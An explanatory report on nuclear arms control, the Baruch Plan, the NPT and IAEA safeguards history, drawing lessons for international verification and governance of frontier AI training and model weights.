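# What past arms control and non-proliferation teach about governing advanced AI

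## Arms control, non-proliferation and advanced AI: the basic terms

Arms control is agreement among states to limit the weapons they hold, test or deploy. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop a weapon, or a dangerous technology, from spreading to those who lack it. States have tried to regulate arms by agreement since the Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907, but many of today's methods come from efforts to control nuclear weapons after 1945. People who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to that record for models. Some propose inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Others propose treaties between rival powers, or technical help to make a rival's systems safer, and one proposal relies on the threat of sabotage.

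Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an AI treaty rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level on an agreed test. Under such a rule, careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones in another country, but each government would want to know whether the other was obeying it.

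### Arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation and confidence-building

States that distrust each other still have reasons to accept limits on their weapons. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an arms race as a cycle in which each state builds up its forces in response to the other. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so each side sees the other's buildup as a threat. In a crisis, a state with a temporary lead may decide to strike before it loses that lead.

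Arms control interrupts that cycle while leaving the weapons in place. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026), still enough for enormous destruction. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the purpose of such treaties was a stable balance, in which neither side could disarm the other by surprise and neither had to keep racing.

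Disarmament means giving up weapons. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and then voluntarily dismantled it, and in the 1990s it let IAEA inspectors go anywhere at any time to confirm that nothing remained.

Non-proliferation aims to stop a weapon from spreading to states that do not have it. Its main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and recognised five nuclear-armed states. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promised not to help them do so. All parties also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, so the treaty covers both non-proliferation and disarmament.

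A confidence-building measure is a voluntary or treaty-required step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build. One example is the AI safety channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up during talks in September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It gives the two governments a way to talk about AI dangers but doesn't restrict either country's models.

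### Why uranium and plutonium are the thing to track

A nuclear bomb needs material in which a chain reaction can run fast enough to explode, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which can't sustain such a reaction. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different mass) that can. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by passing uranium gas through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent.

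Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns. A state that wants it for weapons must extract it chemically from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. This step is called reprocessing.

Either route takes large, specialised plants and years of work. Baker calls acquiring weapon-usable material the hardest step in making a bomb, and design and assembly relatively simple. Steel, electronics and conventional explosives have many innocent uses, but a state cannot make a nuclear weapon without weapon-usable uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can therefore focus on these two materials, which are easier to detect and measure than most goods because they are rare and emit radiation. If inspectors can account for all the uranium and plutonium in a country, they can conclude that none has gone into weapons, whatever the country's engineers may know about bomb design.

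Nuclear power depends on the same materials and much of the same equipment as nuclear weapons. A technology with both civilian and military or dangerous applications is called dual-use. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapon material if the operator rearranges them. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while fuel enriched to 4 percent uranium-235 contains 24. A plant that makes ordinary fuel has therefore already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms. Breakout is a rapid move from permitted activity of this kind to a banned weapon or capability, and breakout time is how long that move would take.

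### How developers make a frontier model, and how it spreads

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. To make one, a developer needs thousands of chips designed to carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, housed in a data centre with enough electricity, cooling and cabling for them to work as one machine. Specialists call the chips and the processing they provide "compute". Developers can rent compute instead of owning it. When the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, its new restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

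The next step is the training run. A language model starts as a very long list of numbers with arbitrary values and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The training software shows the model a stretch of text and has it predict what follows. It then measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve that prediction. The chips repeat this over a very large body of text for weeks or months. Developers usually add further rounds in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely.

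The numbers this process produces are the model weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the data centre or the training run. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did, though a company that serves millions of customers runs many copies at once and needs a great deal of compute. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model a little further at modest cost, to give it new skills or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

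Models can spread in several ways. A company may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse and cut customers off. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Someone may also steal them. Baker concentrates on training because training on thousands of specialised chips is comparatively hard to hide, which makes chips the nearest counterpart to uranium. But checking compliance only at the data centre does not address what happens to copies of the weights after training.

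### What verification is for

Verification is the set of methods parties use to check that others keep an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a companion handbook to the lexicon by UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, divides the purpose of verification into detection, deterrence and confidence-building.

Detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. The IAEA, for instance, schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that inspectors would notice a theft or diversion before a state could turn the material into a weapon. Critics whom Baker cites think these intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges work much faster than the ones the planners had in mind. Advances in technology can thus make an inspection system too slow even if the treaty stays the same.

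Verification can deter cheating even when detection is imperfect. A government considering cheating cannot be sure whether its activity will stay hidden, or for how long, and several independent sources of information increase the risk of being caught. But if a government is willing to accept the consequences of being caught, UNIDIR and VERTIC note, verification can do little to stop it, and the other parties need some means of enforcement or defence.

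Verification also benefits honest parties by letting them show that they are honest. A state can abuse this by cooperating at the sites it has chosen to reveal and claiming that it is complying everywhere else too.

Mayhew and colleagues say that checking must give "sufficient confidence", and that complete confidence is unattainable. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the damage a hidden violation could do. Hiding a tenth of an arsenal matters much less when a state has 4,000 warheads than when it has 100. If the agreed number is zero, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences. Inspections therefore need to be closer when states agree to deeper cuts.

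### Declarations, satellites and inspectors

Most systems of verification start with declarations, in which each state reports what it has and where. Detailed declarations are useful even when a state plans to cheat, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, another state would need to know about many sites to prove the figure false, but if Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base may be enough. False accounts also tend to contradict other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration. The IAEA described the discrepancy in a report that concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

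National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance from outside. The first US-Soviet missile treaties relied on them entirely. They work well for large objects such as missile silos, and neither side has to admit foreign inspectors. To keep them effective, some treaties ban jamming satellites and hiding mobile missiles under nets. They are much less useful for small objects inside buildings, so Mayhew and colleagues expect a future treaty on warheads themselves to need more intrusive visits.

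In an on-site inspection, inspectors enter the facility. Much of their work is simple, such as counting items, measuring them with a tape and tipping containers to feel their weight. They also carry radiation detectors, fit seals that reveal tampering, install cameras, and wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles for laboratory analysis. Short notice and random selection make it harder for the host to hide evidence before they arrive. Some agreements also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors can visit places the state never listed.

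Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the IAEA uses to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The hardest part is detecting undeclared facilities, which are sites that a state should have reported to inspectors but did not.

Every one of these tools requires the host to give up some secrecy. A current list of missile locations helps an inspector but would also help an enemy choose targets. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe the usual bargain as reciprocal, with each party wanting maximum access to the others but able to expect it only by granting the same. An AI company would have similar fears about inspectors near its model weights and software.

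### The questions to put to each case

Whether compliance can be checked depends on what the agreement limits, how easily a state can hide it, and how much access the parties will tolerate. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type: safeguards with expanded access, the later US-Russian missile treaties, and the sensor network that listens for nuclear tests. This record is encouraging, though it would not include violations that nobody discovered. Baker also finds that weaker, earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Good verification seems to have come after bad experiences with poorer versions, and AI may not allow time for that.

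A state acting alone can watch a rival from orbit, refuse to export key equipment, or sabotage and bomb the rival's facilities. None of this requires an agreement, so it avoids long bargaining over access, but it may only delay the problem rather than solve it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged in November 2026 that US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force Tehran to negotiate away its programme had not so far succeeded.

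Arms control agreements can fail or end because of cheating, but also because of politics, cost or neglect. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 missile treaty, because it objected to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties' failure to make full use of the joint commission that existed for such disputes. The NPT specifies no penalties for cheating, so even when the IAEA reports a clear and serious case to the United Nations Security Council, governments still have to decide what to do.

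### The position in late 2026

No binding limit now applies to the size of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Kremlin said the next day that both sides saw a need for prompt talks, the Los Angeles Times reported, but no successor has followed. The NPT's review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Frontier AI also appears to have no binding international limit. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue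 amid AI tensions*. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what anyone may train. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

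## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: what states would and would not sign

The United States made the first detailed proposal for international control of nuclear technology in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a position to take there. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency in Tennessee, chaired the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led much of their thinking. The result is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

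### Ownership in place of inspection

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors and unanimously concluded that it would fail. Because the technology is dual-use, inspectors would often have to guess at a government's intentions. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want that job, and those who took it would fall behind the engineers they were watching and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. The consultants also expected that a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own, which would create more suspicion.

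The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into bomb material and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep ordinary research and power reactors under licence. Inspectors would still look for hidden mines and plants, but their task would be simpler because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start with a decisive lead.

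The Authority would supply national reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. Denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years written for people working on AI.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement action. Baruch insisted in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to develop the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*,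 the consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch made other major changes besides enforcement, which the Department of Energy's historians regard as his only one. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he made a survey of uranium resources an early step. That survey would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States had given up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

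Baruch promised that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once a system of control was working and penalties were in place. This order favoured Washington, but Acheson's committee had already written that the United States need not stop production when the Authority opened, and had named no date for stopping. The committee had also worried about the talks themselves, estimating that the information needed to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

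### Why Moscow refused, and whether any version could have passed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would ban the bomb, destroy existing weapons within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by early 1947 it had failed.

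One explanation for the Soviet refusal is Baruch's terms, above all the attack on the veto. Yet that clause was probably of little practical value to either side. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which a veto could not have removed. Another explanation is that any plan starting from an American monopoly would have preserved it for a time. Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the refusal to Stalin's unwillingness to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or even a brief freeze of the American lead. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly charged that the plan would preserve the American monopoly.

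Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Monitoring close enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a mortal danger to the Soviet Union. American support was also weak. Officials who believed General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, saw little reason to give up their lead. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

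The Soviet record suggests that Stalin would not have given up the bomb under the Baruch Plan. He had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own papers. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that autumn that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Gromyko's recollection alone would be weak evidence, but the crash programme shows that the bomb was already a priority for Stalin at the time.

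Softer terms would therefore probably have changed little except who took the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if the world had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two powers had been roughly equal in both conventional and nuclear strength.

### The bargain of 1968

The two superpowers reached rough nuclear equality later. They had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. By the late 1960s, each could expect to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by then, and both superpowers could see the number of nuclear states growing.

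Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. The timing fits this argument, but the NPT also required far less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan would have. Other countries made most of the sacrifices. The superpowers kept their arsenals and admitted no inspectors to their weapons plants, so the conflict between transparency and security that had ended the earlier talks hardly affected them.

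The main articles divide the bargain as follows:

- Under Article I, the nuclear-armed parties promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a state without them to make them.
- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to acquire or make them.
- Under Article III, those other parties accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and every party agrees to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards.
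- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.
- Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

A country that makes a bomb has plainly broken Article II, but a breach of Article VI is harder to establish because that article obliges the parties to pursue negotiations and sets no deadline. Article IV does not say whether peaceful use includes enriching uranium. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

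Under Article IX, a state has the privileged status of a nuclear-armed state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which had not, objected that the treaty used a date to divide states permanently. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have since tested weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them but does not confirm it. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. France and China qualified for the privileged status but did not join until 1992.

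### India's test and the suppliers' club

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India had not broken the NPT, since it had never signed it, but the test showed that civilian help could let a country build a bomb sooner.

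The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in 1975. Its members agreed on a list of nuclear materials and equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards and promised not to use the items for explosives. They also agreed to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the guidelines through its own export laws. Because the group is not part of the NPT, France could belong to it long before joining the treaty.

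The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed a gap but added to the grievance over status. Buyers had signed a treaty that promised the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology, and a group of sellers now decided what that meant. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from its rule that customers must place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. India had stayed outside the treaty and built weapons, yet it gained access to much of the civilian trade that other states had given up weapons to get.

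### The review conference of 2026

The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons lost the leverage of a future renewal vote. The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without one.

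The 2026 drafts show what states disagreed about. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the fourth and final one. Negotiators dropped calls for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. They also cut a long passage on Iran's safeguards violations and the attacks on its nuclear facilities to one paragraph, which included the line that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegate said he would have accepted the final draft and blamed Iran for blocking it. Iran's delegate answered that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and that the United States, Britain and France were violating their duty to disarm.

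Iran was the immediate obstacle, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that Do Hung Viet, the conference president, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". So far the damage is mainly to the treaty's standing, because a failed review releases none of the 191 parties from their promises. The next conference is due in 2031.

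### What writers on AI take from the two cases

Zaidi and Dafoe draw encouragement from how far the 1946 proposals got. Ideas that officials would normally have dismissed became American policy within months because the bomb was a shock and the war had just discredited ordinary politics. They note that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed a nuclear pact with Moscow to the Cabinet just before he retired, and they suggest looking to departing officials for similar boldness. But the opportunity was brief, and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, after a Soviet spy scandal and growing tension over Iran and Turkey. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that AI may not produce an event as vivid as Hiroshima before governments have to decide.

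Boudreaux and colleagues draw a more cautionary lesson from the Baruch Plan, arguing that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

That objection bears on "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs, chips above all, from countries that stayed out. The benefit-sharing resembles Article IV, and the withholding resembles the suppliers' club. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) use the name "NPT+" for a regime that combines non-proliferation with norms on how the states that have a technology may use it. This would fill a gap, since the NPT has no rule on the use of nuclear weapons. But promises by the privileged states have been the weakest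 part of the nuclear bargain, and a reference to "no first use", a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, was dropped from the 2026 drafts. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider reviving international control on the Acheson-Lilienthal model, while accepting that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

### Could shared benefits buy restraint?

A government deciding whether to forgo its own frontier models would weigh what members offered it against the value of independence. Nuclear power made that comparison fairly easy for many countries, because they could buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant and had other ways to make electricity. AI has uses across the economy and the armed forces, so shared access would be worth more than reactor fuel was. But independence would be worth more too, and a cut-off would do more harm. Zaidi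 and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little further strategic advantage once a state can reliably retaliate, while nobody can yet see a comparable plateau for AI.

The form of sharing also matters. If members sold access over the internet, they could read a customer's requests and cut the customer off in a dispute. If they handed over model weights instead, the recipient could not be cut off but could remove the safeguards, much as "denatured" fuel turned out to be no barrier to a bomb. Sharing chips would raise the same problem as India's reactor, since a recipient could use them to train its own model. Sharing revenue would be less dangerous, but it would give a government no control over systems its hospitals or army had come to depend on.

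Guaranteed access to frontier models might well persuade a country to give up training its own if it could not afford to do so anyway. Most parties to the NPT were in a similar position, since they had no programme to build the bomb they renounced. This holds only while training stays expensive. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. China, whose companies already train advanced models, is closer to the Soviet Union of 1946, and an offer of access to American systems would give it little reason to stop. It would be more likely to want equal limits on American developers from the start. Baruch's plan delayed equal limits until the controls were working, and the NPT sets no date for them.

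## Nuclear inspections by the IAEA: what they caught and what they missed

Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his Atoms for Peace speech of 1953, and governments founded it in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature. At first its inspectors checked only the reactors and materials that a state had agreed to put under safeguards. From 1970 the NPT greatly expanded their job by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, the standard text for these agreements also gave inspectors an explicit right to use seals and cameras.

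### From declaration to Security Council

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and describing the design of each plant that will handle it. Inspectors use the design to divide the plant into areas and to choose the points where they will measure material going in and out. The plant's operator keeps a running account of the material in each area, and the state sends regular reports to the IAEA.

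About once a year the operator measures everything actually present and compares it with the account. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) gives the comparison as an equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock expected from the books. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the expected stock minus the measured stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 900 and ships 880, it should have 120. If the operator then measures only 117, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

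At an ordinary power reactor, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, some MUF is normal, because every measurement has an error and material sticks to the equipment.

A dishonest operator could falsify the books, so inspectors compare them with other records, weigh containers and send samples to laboratories. The glossary lists tricks to watch for, such as replacing fuel with dummy assemblies, overstating the amount lost as waste, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Seals and cameras help inspectors detect tampering between visits, and if a container's seal is intact, they don't have to measure its contents again.

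If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's director general can take it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and reports any violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if no permanent member vetoes them. Governments therefore decide both whether the inspectors' evidence shows a violation and how to respond to it.

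### What a one percent error means

To judge how much missing nuclear material would matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, which forms when thorium is used in a reactor | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
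| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These figures allow for losses during manufacture, and a bomb could contain less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent, and the agency is already short of money.

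The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month. But it estimates in its glossary that a state with plutonium metal, and everything else ready, could turn it into bomb components in seven to ten days. Inspectors could therefore meet their goal and still detect the loss only after the components had been made.

Reprocessing plants are especially hard to check because so much plutonium passes through them in liquid form. Japan has been building a large one at Rokkasho for more than thirty years. *Construction of Tohoku nuclear-fuel reprocessing plant ongoing after 30 years* (The Japan Times, 2025) reports that the operator was fairly confident of finishing in fiscal 2026. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 percent of such fuel is plutonium, or about 8 tonnes a year at full capacity, though Japan's power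 companies expect 6.6 tonnes, according to SRS Watch (2023), an American campaign group.

The IAEA's standard for such plants, which dates from the 1970s, assumes an uncertainty of 1 percent in the yearly balance. One percent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, so a loss of one significant quantity (8 kilograms) is only a tenth of the expected error.

The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. They must set the MUF level that triggers an alarm high enough to avoid frequently accusing honest operators. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years, then on the usual statistical assumptions the alarm level must be 1.645 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 80 kilograms, that is about 132 kilograms. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm, which brings the total to 3.29 × 80,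 or about 263 kilograms. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kilograms, more than thirty significant quantities.

More frequent measurement helps. If the operator closed the balance every month, each balance would cover about 670 kilograms, and by the same arithmetic inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could stay below the detectable amount by taking a little each month.

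Operating plants have had problems of this size. At a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel at Tokai, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, six years after the plant opened. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments could measure it there only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. After two years and $100 million spent cleaning and replacing equipment, the figure was below 10 kilograms.

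A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, was an unplanned test of how quickly material accounting can detect a loss. Starting in 2004, liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped from a broken pipe onto the floor of a sealed chamber. Although the plant's operator had earlier claimed to track material in nearly real time, accounting staff took eight months to spot the discrepancy. They still found it before the safety instruments revealed the leak.

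Jones (2020) argues in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?* that countries without nuclear weapons should not have plants like Rokkasho at all, partly because a government could also seize the plutonium openly. The accounting figures alone would not justify that conclusion. A thief at Rokkasho would also have to get plutonium past cameras, radiation detectors and inspectors. But when the IAEA says that nothing has gone missing from such a plant, it is relying on those barriers as much as on the accounting.

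### Iraq: correct accounts and a secret programme

The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq, and measurement error did not cause it. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, and found it all there.

Iraq was meanwhile running a large weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, engineers were installing machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people abroad expected anyone to revive it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had warned that inspectors might not recognise a factory that worked on a new principle. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme even though this method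 was old, and so did Western intelligence agencies.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give it up and to let IAEA inspectors go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi guards fired into the air as inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away parts of enrichment machines. Few governments would accept inspections on such terms unless they had just lost a war.

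The earlier inspectors had done the job they were given. In practice, safeguards checked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was, but did little to check whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA had a legal right to request a "special inspection" at an undeclared place, but it had no good way of learning where to look and had never requested one there.

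### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named for the two years it was supposed to take, to give inspectors a way to check whether states' declarations were complete. The agency could introduce some changes under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. The Board approved those powers in 1997 in the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement.

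A state with an Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, research related to making nuclear fuel and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit and take samples at places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice. They also receive multiple-entry visas, so a government can't delay a visit by processing visas slowly.

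The IAEA also began to study each country as a whole. Its analysts work out the routes a state could take to get bomb material. In one route from the IAEA's glossary, the state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the product to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then look for signs of each step, so a state has to hide every part of its programme.

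The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a country with an Additional Protocol remains in peaceful use if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. The conclusion is still inferred from finding nothing, and Lyman cites the IAEA's own head of safeguards, who admitted that the new powers could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden site. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but no state is required to accept one, and Iran applied its protocol for some years and then stopped.

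### North Korea: caught within months

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the country said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in and around the reprocessing equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and had the particles analysed.

The analysis could show roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. One form, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. Chemists remove the americium when they extract plutonium from used fuel, so the amount in a particle depends on how long ago they did this. The Yongbyon samples pointed to purification on at least three occasions, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed what looked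 like two hidden waste stores.

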